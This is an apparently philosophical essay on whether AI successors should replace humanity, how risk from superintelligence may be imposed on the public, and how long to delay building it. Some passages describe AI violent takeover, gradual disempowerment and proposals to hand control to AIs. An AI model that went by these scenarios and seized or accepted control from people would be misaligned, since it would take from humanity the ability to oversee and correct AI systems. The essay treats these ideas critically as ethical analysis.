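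Shiller has a good answer to the objection that struggle and imperfection make human lives better. Evolution is unlikely to have given people exactly the right amount of misery, and designers could give artificial beings whatever obstacles are good for them. He is less convincing when he says improving humans would be harder than building new minds. A civilisation that understood minds well enough to design ideal ones would probably be very good at medicine too.

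His other reason for not simply improving humans is that they are expensive to keep. If a planet has resources *R*, each life uses *c* of them and each life contains well-being *w*, the total well-being is

*W* = *R* · *w* / *c*.

If artificial lives were twice as good as human ones and used a tenth of the resources, the same planet would support twenty times as much well-being. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how most of the gain could come from lives needing fewer resources, and a fairly small part from lives being better.

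### Whether the successors would be conscious

If the successors felt nothing, *w* would be zero and replacement would destroy everything Shiller wants to increase. Bostrom has compared such a future to a Disneyland without children, because it would have impressive technology but nobody to enjoy it.

Shiller expects machine consciousness because artificial parts can increasingly do what neurons do. If engineers combined enough of these parts in the right way, the result would act as people do, and he thinks it would be hard to deny that it had experiences. The neuroscientist Anil Seth disagrees. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he argues that computation may not be enough and that consciousness depends on being a living organism. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on the current path, though more plausible if AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing.

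Some people who share Seth's doubts point out that AI systems lack autopoiesis, the way organisms build and maintain themselves. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, doubts that consciousness requires it and argues that engineers could give it to AI anyway. He may well be right, but that would remove only one reason for doubt.

Behaviour is also weaker evidence of feeling than it was when Shiller wrote in 2017, because developers now train language models on vast numbers of human descriptions of pain, love and boredom. A model could describe feelings convincingly whether or not it had any. Greater intelligence does not settle the question either. Klotz treats intelligence and consciousness as distinct, and Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, declines to assume that intelligence,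 sentience and morality rise together. A company could therefore build a superintelligence without knowing whether it had created a successor that could feel anything.

### Whether their aims would be worth anything

Consciousness alone is a weak reason for humans to step aside for machines, because a conscious being can be miserable or cruel. Yet it is the only condition in the title of the cosmologist Martin Rees's episode of Faggella's podcast, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. Van Belle mentions the possibility of creating AIs that suffer continuously. Shiller assumes that designers will avoid this, but current training shapes a model's goals only indirectly, and a rushed developer would have little chance to check whether the model was living well.

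Suppose a superintelligence spent the next billion years contentedly calculating the digits of pi. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Schwitzgebel sets out several theories of what makes lives matter, and they have different implications for this machine. If pleasure is what counts, the machine might matter far more than any person. In some other theories, rational capacities count instead. On another kind of view, the distinctive feature of human lives is the capacity to flourish in activities such as intimate friendship, and a machine that only calculated alone might have a poor life however happy it was.

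Philosophers have argued about these theories for centuries without agreeing. People who choose a successor would in practice have to pick one, and a mistake could be permanent.

### Whether better lives for others would justify ending ours

Shiller's fourth premise applies only if replacement requires comparatively little sacrifice from the living. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gives the best reason to doubt that the sacrifice would be small. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he imagines someone who will live a normal lifespan but knows that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after their death. Scheffler expects that many of this person's activities would still come to seem pointless. A cancer researcher, for example, might see little point in working towards a treatment that is fifty years away.

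Scheffler also considers a world in which everyone has become infertile. Nobody dies early, but he still expects widespread despair, because so much of what people value depends on others living after them. Shiller's gradual extinction closely resembles this, except that the last humans would live alongside artificial beings.

Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that robots and other artificial beings could provide a "collective afterlife" of human-like lives that continue after ours. How much difference this would make is open to dispute. It would probably satisfy a mathematician who wanted someone to finish a proof, but it would do less for somebody trying to cure a human disease or keep a language alive for their grandchildren. Artificial offspring could also provide this afterlife alongside human descendants, so Danaher's argument gives no reason to replace human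 descendants with them.

Another reply is that humanity may be worth keeping even if something better could replace it. G. A. Cohen argued that people have reason to preserve valuable things that already exist rather than trade them for slightly more valuable ones. Few parents would exchange their child for a happier one. Shiller challenges critics to name something valuable in humanity that artificial beings could not reproduce. Cohen would answer that even if they reproduced every valuable *kind* of thing, people would still have lost the particular things they valued. But this argument is less persuasive against a successor with twenty times as much well-being than against one whose lives are 10% better.

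In his 2006 essay "The Human Prejudice", Bernard Williams argues against judging humanity from outside. Sutton invited Patel to do this when he asked him to step aside from being human and take the point of view of the universe. Williams thinks the universe has no point of view, so humans are neither important nor unimportant to it. They matter to other humans, who need no further justification for caring about them. If wise and benevolent aliens concluded that the world would be better without people, and some humans agreed, Williams thinks the right question to ask those humans would be which side they are on.

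Shiller anticipates this kind of loyalty and compares it to bias in favour of one's own race or sex. The comparison is uncomfortable, since racists also ask which side people are on. But racism typically harms people who already exist, whereas continuing to have human children does no harm to machines that nobody has built. This defence of loyalty to humanity becomes much weaker once conscious machines exist, because people might then have to switch them off or keep them in servitude to preserve the human future.

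*Why I am not a successionist* compares two cases to illustrate why the origin of a successor might matter. In the first, apelike ancestors evolved into humans. In the second, chimpanzees raise llamas for meat until the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. A chimpanzee could reasonably welcome the first change and object to the second, even if the llamas were the better species. The essay still accepts that it is worth trying to build a good successor if human extinction is almost inevitable.

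### Succession by choice, by drift and by force

Defenders of succession can disagree about how it should happen. People could choose it peacefully, knowing what they are creating and willingly making way for it. It could also happen by drift, as Kulveit and colleagues describe in *Gradual Disempowerment*, with people losing their place through many small decisions that nobody intended to lead to replacement. Or it could happen through a violent takeover, in which AI kills people or seizes control from them.

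A fully voluntary extinction would be slow. If each generation were half the size of the one before, eight billion people would become fewer than a thousand after 23 generations, or about 700 years. It would also be easy to stop, since any community that kept having children would keep humanity going. Under Shiller's own restrictions, humanity would therefore probably shrink but not die out. Ending it altogether would almost certainly mean overriding somebody's wishes. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who wants humans to remain in control, said in a 2024 talk that he disagreed with those who would get rid of people, and added, "we could take a vote on that". Whether a vote could settle the question for the people who lost it is part of the wider problem of consent.

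People could also choose to give up control without dying out. Forethought argued in 2026 for handing control to AIs that reflect on moral arguments, partly because they are likely to be more virtuous than people and better at the rapid decisions an intelligence explosion would demand. One reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that it would be difficult to verify that such AIs were aligned and would stay aligned forever. The philosopher Robert Sparrow would object even if this could be verified. In *Why We Shouldn't Want to Be the Pets of Super-intelligent Machines* (2024), he draws on Philip Pettit's idea that people are unfree whenever someone else has unchecked power over them, however kindly that power is used. By that standard, people under the control of superintelligent machines would be unfree, like pets, even if the machines treated them well.

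Drift is much harder to defend. Competition would select for AIs that are cheap and useful to their buyers, and neither quality makes an AI conscious or gives it a good life. People might agree to every purchase without agreeing to be succeeded by machines. If governments and companies foresaw this and did nothing, people left without food or protection could fairly accuse them of neglect, even if the machines were doing well.

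The wrong is clearest in a violent takeover. If a surgeon kills one patient and uses the organs to save five, most people think the surgeon has wronged that patient. Machines that killed eight billion people to make room for happier beings would wrong them in the same way. Human settlers hunted the moa of New Zealand to extinction, which seems to count against a claim by Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google that history contains virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes the 2023 event where he said this.

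The table gives each writer's position, or what it implies where the writer does not address a case directly.

| Writer | Peaceful, by choice | By drift | By violent takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Approves | Accepts it as the course of evolution | Hopes for a comfortable retirement instead |
| Sutton | Approves | Accepts it only if people go along willingly | Rejects it as imposed |
| Shiller | Approves if the new lives are much better and the cost to people is low | Has no reason to expect better lives | Rejects it |
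| Faggella | Approves if the successor is worthy | Has no reason to expect a worthy one | Has no reason to expect a worthy one |
| Williams | Lets people refuse without further justification | Lets people resist | Lets people resist |
| Sparrow | Objects to life under even a friendly superintelligence | Objects | Objects |

### What a defender of succession should want now

Superintelligence built in a hurry would not meet the conditions that most of these defenders of succession set. Shiller's argument requires designers who can choose what their creations are like, and Faggella's requires some way to recognise a worthy successor. Sutton wants change to be voluntary. Moravec asks for the least, but even he thought that a comfortable retirement for humans would take "advance planning and diligent maintenance".

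A defender might answer that waiting wastes an enormous amount of future happiness. Suppose that the human future is worth 1 and the successors' future is worth *V* if they are conscious and living well, which has probability *p*, and nothing otherwise. Handing over now has an expected value of *pV*. Suppose instead that people wait until they can tell, which uses up a fraction *d* of the successors' future, and hand over only if the answer is yes. That is worth

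*pV*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*),

so waiting is better whenever *d* is less than (1 − *p*) / *pV*.

If *V* is 20 and *p* is 0.1, waiting is worthwhile even if it means losing 45% of the successors' future. Someone who puts *p* at 0.9 should still be willing to give up about half a percent of that future in order to wait, which is more than 5,000 years if it would last a million. The case for waiting is stronger if a bad successor might suffer, and so be worse than nothing.

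The calculation holds only if people survive the wait and eventually learn the answer. Shiller thinks it very reasonable to hold that nobody can ever know whether an artificial mind is conscious, in which case waiting for proof would mean waiting forever. Even then, a defender of succession could guard against being wrong by reserving 1% of resources for humans, which would lower the successors' well-being by about 1%. An uncontrollable superintelligence might not respect the reservation, so supporters of succession also have a reason to care about alignment.

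Forethought's argument from speed depends on an intelligence explosion being under way. If AI is already forcing decisions faster than people can make them, handing control to a thoughtful AI may be better than struggling to keep up. But that is no reason to start the explosion, and a slower pace would give people more time to find out which AIs deserve their trust.

Uncertainty about consciousness is also a problem for developers who plan to stay in control. Rifat reports Sutton's view that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. Keeping a conscious superintelligence under permanent control might seriously wrong it. If the system were not conscious, controlling it would wrong nobody, but letting it replace humanity would be a catastrophe. Klotz argues that whoever creates a new kind of intelligent being is responsible for ensuring that it can flourish. A developer that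 cannot tell whether its system has experiences cannot know whether it owes the system anything, or whether the system should replace humanity.

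## Whether anyone may take this risk for everyone else

Someone who expects superintelligence to turn out well can still object that a few companies are deciding for everyone. Those companies would expose eight billion people, hardly any of whom have had a say, to some chance of extinction or permanent loss of control. Aguirre objected in October 2025 that "nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK" (quoted in Hardin).

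His complaint is about risk imposition, which means exposing people to a chance of harm they have not agreed to. It applies whether or not the expected benefits exceed the expected harms. An expected total is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability, so it leaves out who bears a risk and who chose it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) compares exposing one person to a 90% chance of death with exposing each of a hundred people to a 1% chance. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the calculation favours exposing the one person. It also gives the same result for a climber who accepts a 1% chance of death and a stranger whom somebody secretly exposes to the same chance.

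### How a right against risk can allow driving

If people have a right not to be killed, they may also have a right that nobody raise their chance of being killed. If that second right were absolute, it would forbid driving, because every driver slightly raises that chance for everyone in town. Requiring drivers to ask permission first would not help, because any resident could then veto any driver, a result the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "a society of stalemates".

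Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), asked how likely an act must be to violate someone's right before taking that risk is itself a violation. He doubted that philosophers who believe in rights could answer with a threshold, since they think that stealing even a penny violates a right. A threshold for each act would also let the total risk grow as more companies acted. If the law let every company impose an independent 1% risk and ten did so, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%.

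Nozick's own answer relies on compensation. People may forbid an act that is too dangerous, but if it is a normal and important part of life, they must compensate whoever they stop. Someone forbidden to drive because of epilepsy, for example, should get help with the cost of taxis. Someone forbidden to play Russian roulette on strangers is owed nothing. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains that he used the same reasoning to justify a minimal state, which may stop people from enforcing their own rights because this frightens and endangers others, but must compensate those it stops. Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, called Nozick's solution "radically mistaken" and thought its failure showed the limits of reasoning from an imagined world without government.

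Judith Jarvis Thomson's essay "Imposing Risks" separates the act from its result. In her example, she turns on her stove and, by a freak accident, kills her neighbour. She thinks she ought not to have caused the death, but that turning on the stove was permissible. Critics reply that these cannot both be true. Either way, turning on a stove is permissible partly because it is so unlikely to kill anyone. Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers carries a risk of about 17%. The median estimate for extinction or permanent disempowerment in the latest AI Impacts survey was 10%. That figure is a guess, and it covers more than death and more than one company's decision. But building superintelligence would be comparable to turning on a stove only if the figure were many thousands of times too high.

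Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, starts from the premise that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, but that other considerations can override this right. He proposes that a fair exchange of risks does so. For example, one person may drive near another because the other may do the same, and both gain from living where people drive. The risks need not be of the same kind, as long as the whole system of risk-taking is equitable and benefits the person exposed.

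Contractualists such as T. M. Scanlon think an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Whether they could reasonably reject a principle that allows a risky act depends on whether they judge the act by their prospects beforehand (*ex ante*) or by what happens to them (*ex post*). Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015) illustrates the difference with a case that Rüger also discusses. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. One saves all of them but leaves each with a permanent limp. The other gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. About a thousand children would die with the riskier vaccine, and *ex post* their objections outweigh anyone's objection to a limp. But *ex ante* each child has good reason to prefer the riskier vaccine. Frick judges by prospects, and driving passes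 his test because nearly everyone's prospects are better in a world with cars.

Contractualists disagree about this. Rüger prefers an amended *ex post* view. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, would count both the harms that happen and the risks people have to live with. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that judging by prospects cannot explain why victims of ordinary risky practices should receive compensation. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, objects more broadly that contractualist limits on risk, where they differ from adding up harms and benefits, work only in a few odd cases and would rule out all action if people applied them to ordinary conduct. That is a serious problem for contractualism as a general guide to risk, but it matters less here because building superintelligence is very far from ordinary conduct.

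### Whether superintelligence passes the same tests

Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, suggests sorting people by whether they bear a risk, benefit from it or decide about it, and then looking for troubling combinations. The obvious one is someone who decides and benefits without bearing the risk, like a factory owner who lives upwind of the smoke. AI executives do bear the risk, since extinction would kill them too, but they chose it, and they would gain far more wealth and power than most people if all went well. Their willingness to take the risk is therefore poor evidence that it is fair to everyone else.

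The benefits could be very widely shared. A cure for cancer would help people who never use a computer, just as ambulances help people who cannot drive. To see how large the benefits would have to be, suppose someone expects to live another *L* years, and superintelligence would either kill them immediately, with probability *p*, or give them *b* extra years. Counting only years of life, they gain if

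(1 − *p*)(*L* + *b*) > *L*, which means *b* > *pL* / (1 − *p*).

At a 10% risk, an adult with 40 years left would need more than 4.4 extra years of life. A child with 75 years left would need more than 8.3, and an old person with nine years left would need more than one. If the benefits were large enough and reached everyone, Frick's test might permit the risk. But the formula leaves out future generations and the chance of living on without control. It also compares building now with never building, although people could build later at a lower risk. And no company has given people an enforceable claim to the benefits.

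The risk is harder to call reciprocal. A farmer in Malawi cannot expose OpenAI's executives to a comparable risk, and if the farmer could, by building another superintelligence, everyone would be in more danger. Many people bear the risk without even using today's AI. In a spring survey of American adults, 26% said they never used AI tools (YouGov, 2026).

Drivers carry insurance that pays the people they injure. After extinction, nobody would be left to pay or be paid, so a developer would have to compensate people in advance for bearing the risk. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one expected death at roughly $13 million. At a tenth of that value, to allow for poorer countries, compensation for a 1% chance of death would be about $13,000 per person, or about $100 trillion for eight billion people, which is close to a year of world output. A superintelligence that went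 well might eventually produce enough wealth to pay this, but people would receive the money only if they had survived.

People can also reduce the risks of driving as they learn about them. When carmakers introduced air bags on a large scale around 1990, the bags caused many injuries that laboratory tests had not predicted. Engineers then studied real accidents and greatly reduced these injuries. People could not do the same after human extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from it.

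Nuclear weapons are a weak precedent for imposing another risk that fails these tests. A defender of the companies could cite them as a risk the world already tolerates, since nuclear-armed states endanger countries that have no such weapons and never agreed to the danger. But many of those countries consider this an injustice and have signed a treaty to ban the weapons. On any of these theories, a company that built superintelligence soon, without asking, would find it very hard to justify doing so. Public approval would help, and the best-known proposal for a ban makes that approval a condition of lifting the ban.

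### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute launched its Statement on 22 October 2025. The ban it calls for would end only with both a scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in. The ban would therefore remain if scientists agreed that the machines were safe but the public still objected, perhaps because people did not want machines to take their place.

The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reported more than 800 signatories on launch day. Zvi counted 32,214 soon afterwards, and the Future of Life Institute listed 134,015 by June 2026. The range of people matters more than the number, since anyone can sign. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* calls the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. They include five Nobel laureates, Apple co-founder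 Steve Wozniak, a papal adviser on AI, Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

Two letters from 2023 help explain the Statement's wording. In March, the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In May, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which Altman and Amodei signed, asked only that reducing the risk of extinction be "a global priority". The new Statement goes further than the May one but would not restrict ordinary AI. Stuart Russell, who signed it, said it was not a ban "in the usual sense" and described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures.

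Zvi's post collects the main criticisms. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked in the White House, called the Statement counterproductive. He thought that enforcing it worldwide would require a global body with dangerous power. Research, in his view, could hardly proceed if developers had to prove safety first. He said he would have kept quiet if the Statement had simply opposed ever building superintelligence. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed with Ball and treated the Statement as a call to stop AI altogether.

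Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour laws are much easier to enforce. He is right, and whoever drafts a ban will have to deal with the difficulty of enforcing it. But people can reasonably object to a risk before they know how to prevent it, as the blogger Scott Alexander argued in defence of the Statement.

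Some signatories had reservations. Soares would have written something different but did not want small differences to divide the opponents of superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called the Statement "basically common sense" but noted that it was not a detailed policy. He also recalled hearing people at OpenAI say that the company had to "sell the public on AGI" or the public would not let the company build it. If that was a common attitude, people at OpenAI knew they might need public consent and saw getting it as a marketing problem.

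One of Zvi's readers asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met the two conditions. Most probably had not. But nobody thought mobile phones had a 10% chance of ending humanity, and the objection is good only if superintelligence is about as dangerous as those earlier technologies were.

### What the polls asked

The Future of Life Institute released a poll with the Statement, and its pollster reported the results in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The table compares this poll with four others. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) and YouGov asked about AI in general. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a set of principles that the institute endorses, includes a poll about superintelligence. Public Citizen, which campaigns for regulation, cites a Gallup poll in its *AI Polling Memo* (2026) that mentioned slower progress as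 a possible downside.

| When | Who | Subject of the question | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September–5 October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | How to develop "Superhuman AI" | 64% said never, or only once it is confirmed safe and controllable | Bryson Gillette |
| The same | The same | How to develop "Expert-level AI" | 56% gave one of those two answers | Bryson Gillette |
| September 2025 | US adults | Keeping rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly | 80% in favour | Public Citizen |
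| 17 February–20 March 2026 | 1,330 US adult citizens | How much the government has done to regulate AI | 65% said "too little" | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| March 2026 | 1,004 likely US voters | Prohibiting superintelligence until proven safe | 69% in favour | *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 US adult citizens | Whether AI should be more or less regulated | 48% said much more, 27% somewhat more | YouGov |

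Majorities in every poll want more caution or more regulation, but the figures depend heavily on how the question is worded. Few people would argue for releasing something before it is proven safe, so a question that includes "until proven safe" encourages agreement. The answers also don't show what proof people would accept or how long they would wait for it.

Before asking respondents how developers should proceed, Bryson Gillette told them that superhuman AI could outmanoeuvre human organisations and improve itself. It also told them that many researchers think such AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, though this timing is disputed. The description was less one-sided than it might sound, because it also said that supporters expect enormous benefits, and few respondents came away believing the step would be quick. Changing "Expert-level" to "Superhuman" raised opposition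 by only eight percentage points, so most people who object to superintelligence under current conditions seem to object to AGI as well.

Even neutral questions can give different impressions of public opinion. When YouGov asked about AI's effects on society, 31% of respondents expected them to be positive. When Annenberg asked about AI's impact on the United States over the next decade, only 17% expected it to be positive. The shares expecting a negative effect were much closer, at 46% and 42%. Opinion may also be getting worse. Gallup (2026) found that Americans, especially young adults, had become more negative about AI after two years of becoming more positive.

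Campaigners have sometimes claimed more than the polls support. Tegmark announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", apparently because only 5% supported the current lack of regulation. The other 95% would include people who were unsure. In the same poll, 16% were content for superhuman AI to be developed through normal business processes or as fast as possible. Bryson Gillette also gives two figures for the share who held this view of expert-level AI, just under one in ten in the summary and 17% in the detailed breakdown, so its smaller numbers need some caution.

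The 64% also combines the 30% of American adults who think nobody should ever build superhuman AI with the roughly 34% who would accept it once someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. Together with the 16% who would go ahead without that confirmation, the second group makes up about half of adults. If there were a real scientific consensus on safety, close to a majority might therefore accept superintelligence, although people may feel differently when they face the actual decision.

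### What would count as public buy-in

The Statement does not define "strong public buy-in". If a poll could show it, campaigners who treat 64% against as decisive would presumably have to accept 64% in favour. Polls are cheap and can reach people who never vote, but respondents answer in a few minutes and face no consequences for a careless answer. Both sides can also spend money to change the result. The Future of Life Institute launched a multimillion-dollar advertising and lobbying campaign for AI regulation in February 2026, and AI companies have far more to spend.

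A vote in a parliament would be better evidence of considered approval, because members can question experts, amend a proposal and lose their seats over it. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* similarly says that decisions about AI's role in society need democratic support and that neither companies nor governments should impose them by decree. A simple majority may not be enough. Many countries require a majority of two-thirds or more to amend their constitution, even though an amendment can later be reversed, so it would be odd to require less for a risk that nobody could undo. People who lost the vote would have less cause to complain than if nobody had asked them, particularly if the law gave them a share of the benefits.

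The harder problem is that every poll in the table covers only the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people. The US Congress has the authority to accept a risk on behalf of Americans, but not on behalf of Indians or Nigerians. An agreement among governments would cover more of the world, but some governments do not represent their people, and the UN General Assembly gives Tuvalu, with about ten thousand inhabitants, the same vote as India. Requiring every country to agree would recreate the stalemate over driving on a larger scale.

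Bryson Gillette also asked respondents who should decide whether and how to develop each kind of AI. For both kinds, their top choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with technology companies fourth. Scientists can estimate a risk better than the public can, but they have no special authority to accept it on other people's behalf. That is a good reason for the Statement to call for public approval as well as scientific agreement.

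No procedure will be perfect, since children cannot vote and future generations cannot be asked. A workable minimum might be approval by large majorities in the legislatures of the countries building superintelligence, and agreement from governments representing most of the rest of the world. No developer has sought nearly that much approval, though it would still fall well short of everyone's consent.

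### People who have not agreed to wait

A ban would also impose a delay on people who have not agreed to it, such as someone with a disease that superintelligence might cure. If building superintelligence is wrong because the rest of the world has not agreed to the risk, then banning it may also seem wrong because these people have not agreed to wait.

One reply is that failing to help people differs from harming them, and that patients have no right to a cure nobody has invented. This answers only part of the objection, because a government enforcing a ban would stop people who are willing to look for the cure. Under Nozick's principle, the companies would probably get no compensation, since building superintelligence is not a normal part of life, but it is less clear what the patients would get.

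Contractualism could even favour the patients. Frick compares individual complaints without adding them together, so one person who is certain to die without superintelligence might have a stronger complaint against delay than any healthy person has against a 10% risk of death. The patient's complaint would be stronger if superintelligence had a 50% chance of arriving in time with a cure, but weaker if the chance were only 2%. But few people would accept that one patient's prospects could justify endangering eight billion others, which is a good reason not to judge by individual prospects alone.

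Since 2018, US federal law has let some people with life-threatening illnesses try experimental drugs without the regulator's permission. This is a better way to respect patients who want to take a risk than building superintelligence, because they mostly endanger themselves. A patient who chose the risk of superintelligence would be choosing it for everyone else too.

People will never all agree to build or to wait, so consent alone cannot settle the matter. But it still gives people a strong reason to want a public body, rather than a company's board, to decide. A legislature that chose to wait could change its mind the following year, though this would not help patients who had died in the meantime.

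## What waiting would cost, and whether the benefits need superintelligence

About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent those deaths, a law that delayed it by ten years would lead to about 600 million preventable deaths, so some people regard building it soon as the humane choice.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives the fullest version of their case. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to speed up medicine so much that doctors could regrow the neurons an Alzheimer's patient has lost, kill every tumour cell without the side effects of chemotherapy, and restore old people to youthful health. It could also reduce dangers that don't come from AI by helping governments avoid wars and stop engineered diseases. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, but Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone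 dies if nobody does.

He therefore compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who can live for a few more months or risk an operation that might add many good years. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because a healthy person has no reason to play it. The surgery analogy represents the benefits fairly, but it leaves out consent, since a surgeon operates only on patients who have agreed.

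Wealth is the other large benefit. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers AI that raises growth to 10% a year, up from the 2% the United States has averaged for 150 years. Incomes double in about 35 years at 2% and in about seven at 10%. American living standards are now around 50 times those of the least developed countries. At 10% growth, those countries would reach today's American level in about 40 years.

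### What a year's delay has to buy

Suppose that *N* people are alive and that superintelligence would prevent *D* deaths a year. If a year's delay lowers the chance of killing everyone by Δ, it saves Δ*N* lives on average and costs *D*. Waiting is worthwhile if

Δ > *D* / *N* = 60 million / 8 billion = 0.75%,

or three-quarters of a percentage point. Strictly, the cost of waiting is a little lower, because superintelligence prevents deaths only if it goes well.

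If a 20% risk falls by a tenth of its value each year, the first year of waiting removes two percentage points. That saves 160 million lives on average, while 60 million are lost to the delay. The gain from waiting shrinks as the risk falls. After ten years the risk is about 7%, and another year would remove only 0.7 points. Waiting would then lose more lives than it saves, so it would be better to build.

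If the risk fell by only a fiftieth each year, the first year would remove 0.4 percentage points, and waiting even one year would lose more lives than it saved. Slow progress on safety would then, oddly, be a reason to hurry. This holds only if nobody can change the rate of progress. If governments doubled it by funding more safety research, the first year would remove 0.8 percentage points, and waiting would again save more lives than it lost.

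The break-even point also depends on what superintelligence would add and on whose lives count.

| Assumption | Fall in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence would prevent all 60 million deaths | 0.75 percentage points |
| Other medicine would prevent half of them anyway | 0.375 points |
| Each person saved gains 10 years, and extinction costs each person 40 | 0.19 points |
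| The next 100 billion people to be born also count | 0.06 points |

At the current rate, 100 billion people would be born in less than 800 years, so even a fairly short human future lowers the break-even point by more than nine-tenths. Delay does no less harm if cures arrive slowly, though. If superintelligence needed ten years to end cancer, starting a year later would still end it a year later. The calculation also leaves out permanent loss of control that kills nobody, and anyone who fears that outcome has more reason to wait.

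### Counting every future generation

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts from a seemingly overwhelming argument for haste. Our local cluster of galaxies has about 10^13 stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second's delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers could run simulated human minds, the loss would be about 10^29 potential lives a second.

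He then shows that numbers this large favour safety over speed. If the future could last *L* years, people start using it after a delay of *d* years, and they have a probability *p* of losing it altogether, its expected value is proportional to

(1 − *p*)(*L* − *d*).

Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could cause would last years or decades. If *L* is one billion, reducing *p* by one percentage point is worth a delay of about 10 million years. A one-year delay would therefore be worthwhile if it cut the risk by one ten-millionth of a percentage point. Bostrom concluded that people who want to maximise total well-being should concentrate on reducing existential risk.

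That conclusion changes if waiting is dangerous. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the one-off risk of launching against the risk from other causes that builds up each year before launch. If war and disease had a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and superintelligence would remove that danger, a year's delay would have to cut the risk from AI by about 0.1 points to be worthwhile. That is far below 0.75 but a million times higher than Bostrom's figure. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also worried that selfish developers would accept even more risk to save their own lives, so sharing safety techniques with them might encourage them to launch too early.

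Many people don't think we have a duty to bring future people into existence. Bostrom also considered this view in 2003. He wrote that for someone who cares only about people alive now, extinction would be bad because each of them would lose perhaps 40 years of life. Someone with this view would have to balance safety against speed, since people alive now might die of old age before the benefits arrived. Bostrom returned to this problem in 2026.

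### Bostrom's model for people now alive

The new model starts with people who have an average of 40 years left. After a successful launch, they would keep the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. After a failed launch, everyone would die at once. If *x* is the chance of failure, launching now gives people longer lives on average than never launching if

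(1 − *x*) · 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 97%.

This high tolerance for risk depends on superintelligence ending ageing. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

The average also doesn't show who lives. Bostrom notes that *x* could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A launch certain to kill 97% of people and rejuvenate the rest would then pass the test, because 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years. Hardly anyone would accept this, so the test cannot show which risks are acceptable. Bostrom uses it only as a starting point.

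He then looks for the best time to launch. Let *p*₀ be the risk now, *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it, *m*₀ the yearly death rate before launch and *m*₁ the rate afterwards. The delay that gives people the most years of life is

*t** = (1/*r*) · ln[ *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ],

or no delay if the result is negative. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40, because a constant death rate of 2.5% gives people an average of 40 more years. But it also implies that 200 million people die each year, more than three times the real number. Real deaths are fewer now and come mostly in old age, so the model exaggerates the cost of a short wait. The table applies his formula to a starting risk of 20%, first with his death rate and then with the actual one.

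| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay at a 2.5% death rate | Best delay at a 0.75% death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 5% | None | 11 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 8.6 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |

The longest delays in the last column are slightly too long, since people alive today would be older by then and dying faster. Even so, using the actual death rate lengthens the wait from eight months to about ten years. Both columns show, as Bostrom emphasises, that waiting is pointless if safety progress is very slow and that a long wait is unnecessary if it is very fast.

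Changing other assumptions can lengthen or shorten the best delay. With Bostrom's death rate and a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth a year, the best delay is eight months. Valuing each year 3% less than the one before lengthens it to 2.6 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the best delay drops to zero.

Bostrom also allows for people valuing an extra decade more when they have 30 years left than when they have a thousand. He assumes this effect is mild, using a figure from health economics. Ignoring discounting, that figure implies that someone with 40 years left would accept a coin flip between immediate death and about 102 more years. Anyone who would refuse that bet should want a longer wait than his results suggest.

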